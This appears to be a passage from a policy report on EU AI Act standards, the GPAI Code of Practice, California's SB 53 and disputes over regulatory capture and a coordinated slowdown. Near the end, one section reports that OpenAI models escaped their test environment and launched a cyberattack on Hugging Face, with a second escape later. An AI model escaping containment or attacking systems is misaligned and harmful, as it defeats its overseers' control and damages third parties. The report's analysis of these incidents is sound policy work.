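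Some critics think a better balance of members would not be enough. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, argued that standards bodies lack the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. JTC 21 has to deal with such questions, for example how much bias a hiring system may have, whereas earlier harmonised standards mostly dealt with matters such as the flammability of toys.

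### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, make consultants name their clients, and apply rules like those for its own expert groups.

The Commission replied that its expert groups exclude people with conflicts of interest. Applying that rule to JTC 21 would exclude every company that sells AI systems, along with their technical knowledge. On the minutes, the Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that the public must have access to finished harmonised standards, but the Commission considered that this ruling did not cover drafts.

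The first argument is sound, but it does not explain why a company's experts cannot take part under their employer's name. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho was also dissatisfied with the transparency. Her letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest also covers agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

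The European Ombudsman closed her case on transparency in the development of EU AI standards on 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and reviewed the substance of their standards before approving them. It also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Two days later, the Ombudsman published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), with the request in the headline. The decision does not require anyone to publish a list of members.

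*Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) welcomes a Commission proposal to replace the 2012 regulation on standards. The proposal gives Parliament and the member states a chance to write such duties into law.

### ISO/IEC 42001: complying early with the wrong standard

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, in December 2023. A company can hire an auditor to certify that it complies, and some large companies did so quickly. Amazon's cloud business announced its certificate in November 2024, and Anthropic followed in January 2025. If Europe had adopted the standard for the AI Act's quality management rules, certified companies would have finished much of their compliance work before their rivals started.

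Large US technology companies pushed hard for Europe to use ISO/IEC 42001, according to an expert who sat on both the international committee and the European committee, JTC 21. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management.

The standard did not fit the Act because it covers an organisation and its processes, while the Act covers products. It also treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications could satisfy the standard's definition of risk by weighing the cost of wrongful refusals against its profits, but the Act requires it to consider the people it refuses.

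The Joint Research Centre's 2024 brief described ISO/IEC 42001 as not aligned with the EU AI Act in objectives or approach, and the Commission later ruled the standard unsuitable for the Act's article on quality management. JTC 21 agreed to go through the standard line by line, keep what matched the Act and rewrite the rest.

Early certification did not bring the benefit a company might have hoped for, because an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Some of the standard's clauses are still worth reusing, according to the brief, and business customers may want the certificate regardless of its status under EU law. Anthropic also had less at stake than a maker of hiring software, since the Act's article on quality management applies to high-risk systems and Anthropic mainly sells general-purpose models.

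The episode is good evidence against the view that large companies simply get their way in JTC 21. But the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some people involved suspected that companies wanted the delay so that the work would stay at the international level. Nobody has produced evidence of that, and a real disagreement about the text would also have taken time.

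### The standards at the end of 2026

The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025. In October of that year, with several drafts far behind, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts and send them to the working groups for final comments. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments in the next edition.

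These measures probably made early involvement more valuable. Experts who were "already active" came disproportionately from organisations that could afford to take part. Wording that is still there after the enquiry can also stay in force until a second edition, even if commenters have found a fault in it. The enquiry is still open to everyone, as CEN and CENELEC point out, but the people who write a text have an advantage over those who comment on it.

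The quality management standard, then called prEN 18286, was the first to go to enquiry. CEN and CENELEC published it in the summer of 2026, according to Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch* (2026). Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced on 19 October that the standard had been cited in the Official Journal. It appears to be the first standard cited under the AI Act, since the Commission had said in February that there were none.

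A company that follows EN 18286:2026 now has a presumption of conformity for quality management, but no presumption that its data are representative or its system accurate. The quality management duty does not apply yet. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the "Omnibus", a package of simpler digital rules, and the member states gave final approval to its AI part in June 2026. That part delays the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

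Gardhouse and colleagues call the late standards a key reason for the postponement. A company that had prepared for August 2026 spent its money at least 16 months before it had to, while one that had not prepared lost nothing by waiting. Both can now use the extra time to build their procedures around EN 18286.

### The Code of Practice

Legislators added general-purpose models to the AI Act during the negotiations, too late for normal standards work before the rules took effect in August 2025. The Act therefore provided for a code of practice. The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting, independent experts chaired it, and more than a thousand people and organisations took part over nine months. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, and the vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung, lead author of the 2023 white paper in which the threshold of 10^26 operations appeared.

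The AI Act gave model developers the leading role in drafting the Code, with other participants supporting them. Corporate Europe Observatory objected that developers had workshops with the chairs that other participants could not attend. The final Code was published on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, which usually means models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

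By 2026, 24 developers had signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. Many of the smaller signatories have no model with systemic risk, so the most demanding chapter does not apply to them. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code. Signing does not bring a presumption of conformity, which the Commission reserves for harmonised standards. Meta did not sign and is in a milder version of Fir's position. It has the same legal duties as signatories but must show that it meets them in some other way, and it can expect more requests for information.

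### Company frameworks and the safety chapter

Each signatory of the safety chapter must write a "Safety and Security Framework", which is the document Anthropic first published in 2023 under another name. The Code also took over the companies' method of defining levels of dangerous capability and linking safeguards to them. In this respect the early practice clearly did become the common rule. The contents differ more:

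| | Company frameworks | Safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the risk thresholds | The company | The company, which must justify them to the AI Office |
| Harmful manipulation | OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025 | One of four risks that every signatory must assess |
| Outside testing | Mostly optional | Required, with two exceptions |
| If risks are unacceptable | Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer promises to hold back whatever competitors do | The company must not proceed |
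| Who reads the documents | The public | The AI Office, with a public summary where needed |

The Code seems to have influenced the companies on manipulation, rather than the reverse. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the final Code was published. OpenAI had dropped manipulation from its own policy three months before it signed the Code, which requires it to assess that risk in Europe.

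The Code's rule against proceeding when risk is unacceptable is stronger than any in California's or New York's state laws, but the company still defines what counts as acceptable. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the Code for giving developers this kind of discretion throughout. It calls for measures that are "appropriate" or in line with the "state of the art" and leaves the developer to choose and defend them. For AI agents, which act on their own over long periods, the Code lists possible safeguards without requiring any of them.

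### Outside evaluation and "similarly safe" models

The final Code of Practice kept the duty to let outsiders test a model, but in a narrower form. The first draft, in November 2024, called for sufficient independent expert testing before release. The third, in March 2025, made outside assessment a separate commitment, under which independent assessors would examine a model's systemic risks as well as test the model. The final Code moved the duty to an appendix, limited it to testing, and added two exceptions. A developer is exempt if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It is also exempt if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

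To use the second exception, the developer has to show that

- the new model creates no materially different ways to cause the harm in question;
- it scores no higher than the reference model on simple benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin;
- no known difference in its design or abilities is likely to increase the risk.

A more capable flagship model will normally fail the second test, so the exception should mostly cover smaller and cheaper versions, for which repeating a full outside evaluation would add little.

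The comparison resembles the FDA's use of predicates but differs in a way that matters for competition. Any maker of retinal software could name IDx-DR as its predicate. Under the Code, a developer needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, including its safeguards and architecture. The Code assumes that developers know this about their own models, but they will rarely know it about a rival's closed model. An established company can therefore avoid a full evaluation for many of its later models by comparing them with its earlier ones, while a newcomer has to start with one.

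The Code also accepts as a reference a model that was on the market before the safety chapter came out, provided there is no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. That model need not have been evaluated under the Code. The FDA's predicate system has the same weakness, as metal hip implants showed, but the Code limits the damage better because the new model may not score above the reference.

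### Whether US companies weakened the Code

Shortly before the Code was finished, critics alleged that leading US developers had privileged access to the drafting and therefore too much influence on the final text. Gardhouse and colleagues report this concern but do not independently confirm it, because their source is a June 2025 article that one of them, Amin Oueslati, wrote with Paul Nemitz.

The drafts give the claim some support. Besides the changes to outside evaluation, the third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that every developer must assess to a list of risks to consider. But drafters also cut provisions for being unworkable or unsupported by the Act.

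The Code's defenders can reply that the Act put developers at the centre of the process, so separate meetings with them were to be expected, and that independent experts wrote the text. They can also argue that Meta would have been unlikely to reject a text its own industry had written to suit itself, and that Google signed while warning that the Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe. Bengio and his fellow chair Nuria Oliver had presented the first draft as a way to make developers, most of them from outside Europe, follow some basic rules.

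Pressure came from Europe as well as the United States. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone parts of the Act for two years. Companies on both sides of the Atlantic probably made the Code milder than its early drafts, though it still contained more than some of them wanted. They did have access, but there is no good way to tell which cuts resulted from it.

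### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission had little power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order developers to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw models from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with sales of €10 billion is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

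Signatories must send the AI Office their framework within five business days of confirming it. They must also send a report on each model by the time of release, though a developer acting in good faith may take up to 15 business days longer. A panel of scientists can alert the Office to a dangerous model, and companies that build on a model can complain about its developer. But the Act lets the Commission decide whether to step in after a serious incident. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments have the technical staff for this kind of supervision.

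The Commission was also still working out what the Code requires. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets the commitment on who inside a company answers for systemic risk. A signatory must assign responsibility for overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and providing assurance that the system works. The report turns this into a detailed checklist and takes its examples of best practice from other safety-critical industries rather than from AI developers' own policies.

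## Whether the AI rules have raised safety or protected incumbents

Two weeks after SB 53 became law, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company mainly responsible for a rush of state rules that he said was hurting start-ups.

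### The case against the leading companies

Other critics have since extended the argument that a company gains from a law that copies its own practice. They say warnings of catastrophe persuade legislators to act quickly and copy the procedures they can find, which belong to the leading companies. Smaller rivals, they argue, then have to follow procedures that suit someone else's business.

Developers that release their models' weights may be worse off still, because they cannot adopt some of the leaders' safeguards. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that these developers often cannot monitor how people use a model, and that anyone with the weights can cheaply remove its protections. SB 53 does not require monitoring, but a later law could, and that would exclude these developers.

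Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, makes a broader complaint in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026). He takes the danger of misuse seriously but argues that safety has become the reason for letting a few private companies decide who may work on the most advanced models.

The most detailed attack came from Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the leading developers to slow down together. The next day, in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Gomez called those developers a cartel and cited two precedents.

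In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission officially recognised three credit rating agencies without publishing criteria for how others could qualify. It later recognised four more, but mergers had brought the number back to three by 2000. Those three went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. Congress created a formal application route in 2006, but the same three still issue well over 90% of ratings.

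The example of the rating agencies is a good warning about AI auditors, since companies paid the agencies that rated their bonds. It is less relevant to AI developers, because the barrier protected the agencies and not the companies that issued bonds.

Gomez's other precedent is the exemption from competition law that European carmakers obtained in 1985, partly by arguing that cars were too complex and safety-critical for carmakers to give up control over who sold and repaired them. AT&T made a similar argument about telephones. The precedent is relevant to any private agreement among AI developers, but it is a weaker argument against SB 53, which a legislature wrote and which probably does not cover Cohere.

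Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them. His company competes with the ones he accuses and has published its own safety framework.

### The replies

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called Sacks's attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The company's main answer is the exemption for smaller firms. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) points out that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He adds that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, also defended the company.

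The argument resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker claimed to have heard that Amodei expected Anthropic to become perhaps the world's only private company. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that Anthropic denied this and that Amodei said the company tries to write proposals that slow the leaders and help smaller competitors. Sacks replied that an AI agency would create queues for approval and handicap the United States against China. Kahn argues by analogy that safety rules favour big restaurant chains somewhat, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

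SB 53's revenue exemption is a good answer to the claim that the law crushes start-ups. It does not help a company that has just passed $500 million in annual revenue, or a small supplier whose customers ask for the same paperwork the law requires of large companies.

OpenAI's Sam Altman had taken a similar line in 2023, when he wrote on social media that regulatory capture is bad and that rules should exempt models below a capability threshold. OpenAI and much of the industry also opposed SB 1047, the strict California bill. *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, from the AI Now Institute, which is usually very critical of large technology companies, describes them as fighting even that narrow bill as hard as they could. Companies that wanted a strict law as a barrier to rivals could have supported SB 1047, but most of them lobbied against it.

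Some people who work on AI safety have the opposite worry to Sacks's. In *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, the maintainer of the tracker AI Lab Watch judged SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act too weak to make much difference, but noted that trusted experts were more optimistic. The maintainer also suspects that the companies are even more hostile to regulation in private than in public. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that an industry can itself raise the alarm about capture to stop regulation. That is a fair point about the accusers' motives, but it doesn't settle whether the accusation is true.

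### What each company asks for

If the leading companies were using safety rules as a barrier, one would expect them to want roughly the same rules. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the public proposals of five:

| Company | Control over releases | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency that could test frontier models and block dangerous ones | Independent assessors, possibly assigned at random |
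| OpenAI | Testing by the existing federal centre, with no stated view on blocking a release | Independent audits in every state law |
| Google | Developers certify themselves to a body that industry funds and government supervises | Annual audits by established firms, at first of whether a company followed its own process |
| Microsoft (2023) | A regulator that licenses models and the data centres that train them | Testing as part of the licence |
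| Meta | No review before release | None mentioned |

The licence Microsoft proposed comes closest to the control over entry that Stigler described, and none of California, New York or Illinois has adopted one. Meta could afford any of these schemes but wants none of them. Google also signed a statement in July 2026 supporting open-weight models, which it would have had little reason to do if it were trying to shut them out.

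Anthropic asks for the strictest regime, so it best fits the accusation that AI firms use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. But the draft bill it circulated privately was milder than its public proposal, since it let the government block a model only through a court. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would more naturally propose milder rules in public and stricter ones in private. It seems more likely that Anthropic wants rules but also wants to limit what regulators can do to it.

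### The lawsuit over slowing down

Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all publicly agreed with Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, on behalf of all paying subscribers. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that customers get less for their money when rivals agree to develop more slowly than they would under competition.

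*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint traces the agreement to July, when senior employees of several developers signed a statement that described intense pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort. The plaintiffs object only to a private agreement. They accept that any company may slow down by itself, ask for regulation or seek an antitrust exemption.

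These concessions are shrewd, because US law protects companies that petition the government, a protection AT&T tried to claim in the Litton case. But the plaintiffs still have to prove that an agreement existed. Praise for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement, particularly when the essay includes a request for government permission to hold the talks. Altman's reply is more useful to the plaintiffs, since he wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before beginning.

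Amodei had suggested that the government mediate the discussions or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) mentions a July bill from Senators Banks and Schiff that would let AI developers share information about threats. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

Critics see the request for an exemption as a pretext. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose another way to organise the talks. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, says the largest companies want "cartel-like policy" (Information Age, *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says*, 2026).

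This dispute has mixed up sharing safety warnings with agreeing to slow development. A comment from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, on the US agencies' 2026 inquiry into collaboration among competitors proposes asking whether a collaboration is likely to restrict output, coordinate prices, exclude others or suppress innovation. Developers do none of these things when they warn each other about a new way to extract weapons instructions from a model, but they deliberately restrict output when they agree to delay their next models, even for a good reason. A waiver for conversations would therefore not make a joint slowdown legal unless it also covered the agreement itself.

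Ball notes that even sharing safety information could breach antitrust law, and suggests that a government or private governance body act as intermediary. If a public body set the pace, the companies would not need to agree among themselves.

A slowdown by four companies would also help their competitors at first. Meta, Cohere and the Chinese developers could go on as before and catch up, just as producers outside a cartel gain when its members cut output. Gomez's fear of exclusion makes sense mainly if the four then persuaded governments to impose their standards on everyone else. But a slowdown that rivals could ignore would do little for safety, so the four have a safety reason as well as a commercial one to want everyone bound.

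### Research on company influence

The accusation that companies want strict rules was a small part of the first careful study of the subject, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The study drew on 17 anonymous interviews, held in January and February 2024, with people such as congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. The team contacted nobody who was working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and two researchers coded the transcripts independently.

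Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using policy against competitors, and two of them were doubtful. One thought developers had not yet made enough money to worry about protecting a market. The other, an economist, said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars.

The first of these reasons is out of date. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, according to Kahn. The second still holds for the very largest models. A former congressional staffer had already described almost exactly the strategy Sacks later alleged, in which large companies write their existing practices into law to avoid new spending and force competitors to meet the same standard.

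The most common channel of influence was agenda-setting, which came up in 15 interviews, compared with 13 for direct advocacy. Interviewees cited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example, because a published policy can set the terms for a law before anyone drafts one. Most did not think companies had captured US policy. The sample was small and the interviews took place before any AI safety law was in force, so they are better evidence of how companies influence policy than of how much they achieved.

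Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, explain how safety work can weaken regulation. They distinguish techniques that help a company avoid existing law from those that influence future law. Safety evaluations are in the second group. In 2024 Anthropic argued that the science of evaluation was too new for California to legislate in much detail, and OpenAI had made a similar argument to the US government in 2023. On this account, the fact that the science is immature becomes a reason to rely on voluntary commitments, which the companies write.

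The science was immature, and Yew and Judge do not claim that evaluations are useless. Their paper shows what an argument can be used for, but does not show whether it changed any votes. Later events in California only partly fit their account. The state dropped SB 1047's outside audits and shutdown requirement, but it made companies' published promises enforceable.

The newest evidence comes from *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), which collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal rule proposals and requests for information and used language models to extract the sources they cited. Comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. This is evidence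 against the claim that companies are overwhelming regulators with technical material, because their comments should then cite more of it.

Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone provide little evidence that companies capture regulators through information. But companies that can meet with officials may not need to cite sources in their comments, and the study does not cover state legislatures, which passed the binding US safety rules. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, where they see the companies' influence as a threat to the rule of law.

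### Safety before and after the laws

Independent ratings improved before the laws could have had much effect. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, has a panel of experts grade developers in its AI Safety Index:

| Developer | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C |
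| xAI | D- | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| Zhipu | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Not rated | F | D |

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, without enforcement for a year, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The last column could therefore reflect companies preparing for the laws, but not the effects of enforcement. The largest rises between July and December were at Zhipu and DeepSeek, which the American state laws probably don't cover, so the rise in scores is poor evidence that the laws improved safety. The institute also changed its indicators between editions.

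Ratings of the frameworks themselves are lower. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored companies' risk management in July 2025 and gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done better in its October 2024 ratings. Later in 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI assessed twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would score only 52%, so a law that copied the industry's best work would still leave large gaps.

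Disclosure worsened over the same period. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academics at Stanford and elsewhere, gave developers an average of 58 out of 100 in May 2024 and about 40 in December 2025. Stricter criteria account for some of the fall, but the figures still support Anthropic's claim that competition reduces voluntary disclosure.

SB 53 probably produced few new frameworks at first. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all published one before the governor signed the law, and most of the eight signatories of the Seoul commitments that had not published one by December 2025 fell outside it. The European code did more to produce new frameworks. Mistral, one of the eight, signed the code and has a model above the EU's threshold, so it now has to write a framework and send it to the AI Office.

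Since the American law, SB 53, took effect in 2026, a company that departs from its own framework can be accused of breaking the law, not just a promise. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

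The most serious test of the frameworks came that July, when, according to Kahn, OpenAI's models escaped from the closed setting where researchers were running them and launched a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, introduced closer monitoring and tighter test environments, and kept some of its largest runs on hold into August. It was also responding to Astra, an unreleased model that had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks under OpenAI's own framework. Fortune reported another escape and a second pause in late September.

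A company that stops expensive training because of its own thresholds is taking them seriously. But the thresholds did not prevent the first escape, and the fixes did not prevent the next. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it responds to such incidents but does not require it to pause.

Some commitments also became weaker. OpenAI dropped persuasion as a severe risk in 2025. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic stopped promising that it would hold back a dangerous model whatever its competitors did. On this record, the laws made it harder to quietly abandon a published procedure and gave Europe a list of risks that companies cannot drop, but they did little to stop companies from weakening their commitments.

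### Compliance costs and entry

The best-known cost estimates concern ordinary high-risk systems, not frontier models. A 2021 study for the European Commission put the cost of setting up the AI Act's quality management system from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. For a company with annual sales of €5 million, €330,000 is 6.6% of that.

For the largest developers, any plausible compliance cost is tiny relative to revenue. If the safety laws cost Anthropic $30 million a year, as in the earlier example of a fixed cost, that would be less than 0.05% of its August 2026 revenue rate. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is about eight minutes of revenue at the same rate. Neither the costs nor the fines are likely to deter a rival that can pay for a frontier training run.

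Companies have changed releases because of European law, but mainly because of rules other than the AI rules. Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models from the EU in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation, and its 2025 licence for Llama 4 excluded companies based there. The dispute was largely about training on personal data.

New developers kept entering the field. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and two years later it had trained the largest model on Epoch AI's list. A Letter Day's *The Structural Case for Open-Source AI*, an investor's memo from May 2026, counts five families of open models near the frontier (DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, GLM and Mistral) and reports that GLM-5.1 beat the leading American models on one coding test.

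The memo was written to make an investment case, and other tests show a wider gap. Kahn describes an August benchmark in which models must work out the hidden rules of new games. Claude Opus 5 solved 20% of the hardest games, while the other models, American and Chinese, solved less than 5%.

Four of those five families come from China, mostly from developers that the American state laws do not cover. Their success shows that the laws have not closed the market, but not whether a newcomer covered by them would have found compliance hard. The market was also concentrated before these laws passed. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* notes that the companies that dominated online platforms are now at the centre of AI too.

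### The comparison with data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is the best-measured example of a digital rule that affected competition. Websites use outside suppliers for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. Under the GDPR, a site can be responsible for what its suppliers do with personal data, so it has a reason to use fewer suppliers and choose ones it trusts.

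Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked the web technology suppliers of more than 27,000 popular websites. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU, and were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones. Concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from suppliers that handled personal data and from the larger relative shares of Google's and Facebook's services.

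A company can gain share in this way while losing customers. Suppose three suppliers serve 50, 30 and 20 websites. The sum of their squared percentage shares, a standard measure of concentration, is 3,800. If they lose 2, 4 and 8 websites respectively, the measure rises by 11% to about 4,220, even though all three suppliers have shrunk.

In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for a year before the GDPR and six months after. The websites' suppliers all lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share in advertising and analytics. Websites that the law did not bind also cut back on suppliers.

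Johnson and colleagues found that overall supplier numbers and concentration had returned to their earlier levels by the end of 2018, except in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. Both studies cover short periods, and neither measures whether privacy gains justified the loss of competition. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied entry directly and found in 2022 that the GDPR led about a third of the apps on Google's store to leave, while the number of new apps halved.

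The GDPR applies to small companies as well as large ones, so it is a better guide to the EU's AI rules than to SB 53, which has a revenue exemption. But customers may respond to both sets of AI rules as they did to the GDPR. A bank that fears blame for an AI supplier's failures may prefer suppliers with audit reports, and may ask even an exempt start-up for one. The exemption would then protect small companies less than it appears to, especially once audits become routine.

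### Why the cause is hard to establish

Johnson and colleagues could compare thousands of websites, but the American state laws place their heaviest duties on perhaps five companies, so one company's change of policy can look like a trend. Those companies also came under the EU's duties, SB 53 and the EU's enforcement powers within about a year, so the effects of each are hard to separate. Comparing states will not help much, because a developer generally releases the same model and follows the same procedures in every state.

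There is also no natural comparison group. Rogers could compare device types that the FDA had moved to a lighter class with similar types it had not moved, but few AI companies of similar strength fall on opposite sides of the $500 million line. Comparing results before and after the law doesn't isolate its effect either. Anthropic's revenue rate rose more than sevenfold in the first eight months of SB 53, but demand for its coding tools explains that growth far better than a requirement to publish a document.

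The risks are changing as well. If serious incidents rose from 10 to 15 a year while AI agents did four times as much work, the rate per task would fall by more than half, but the public would still face more incidents. Some of the increase might only mean that companies had begun to report them. California is due to publish annual summaries of reported incidents from January 2027, but the first will have no earlier year for comparison.
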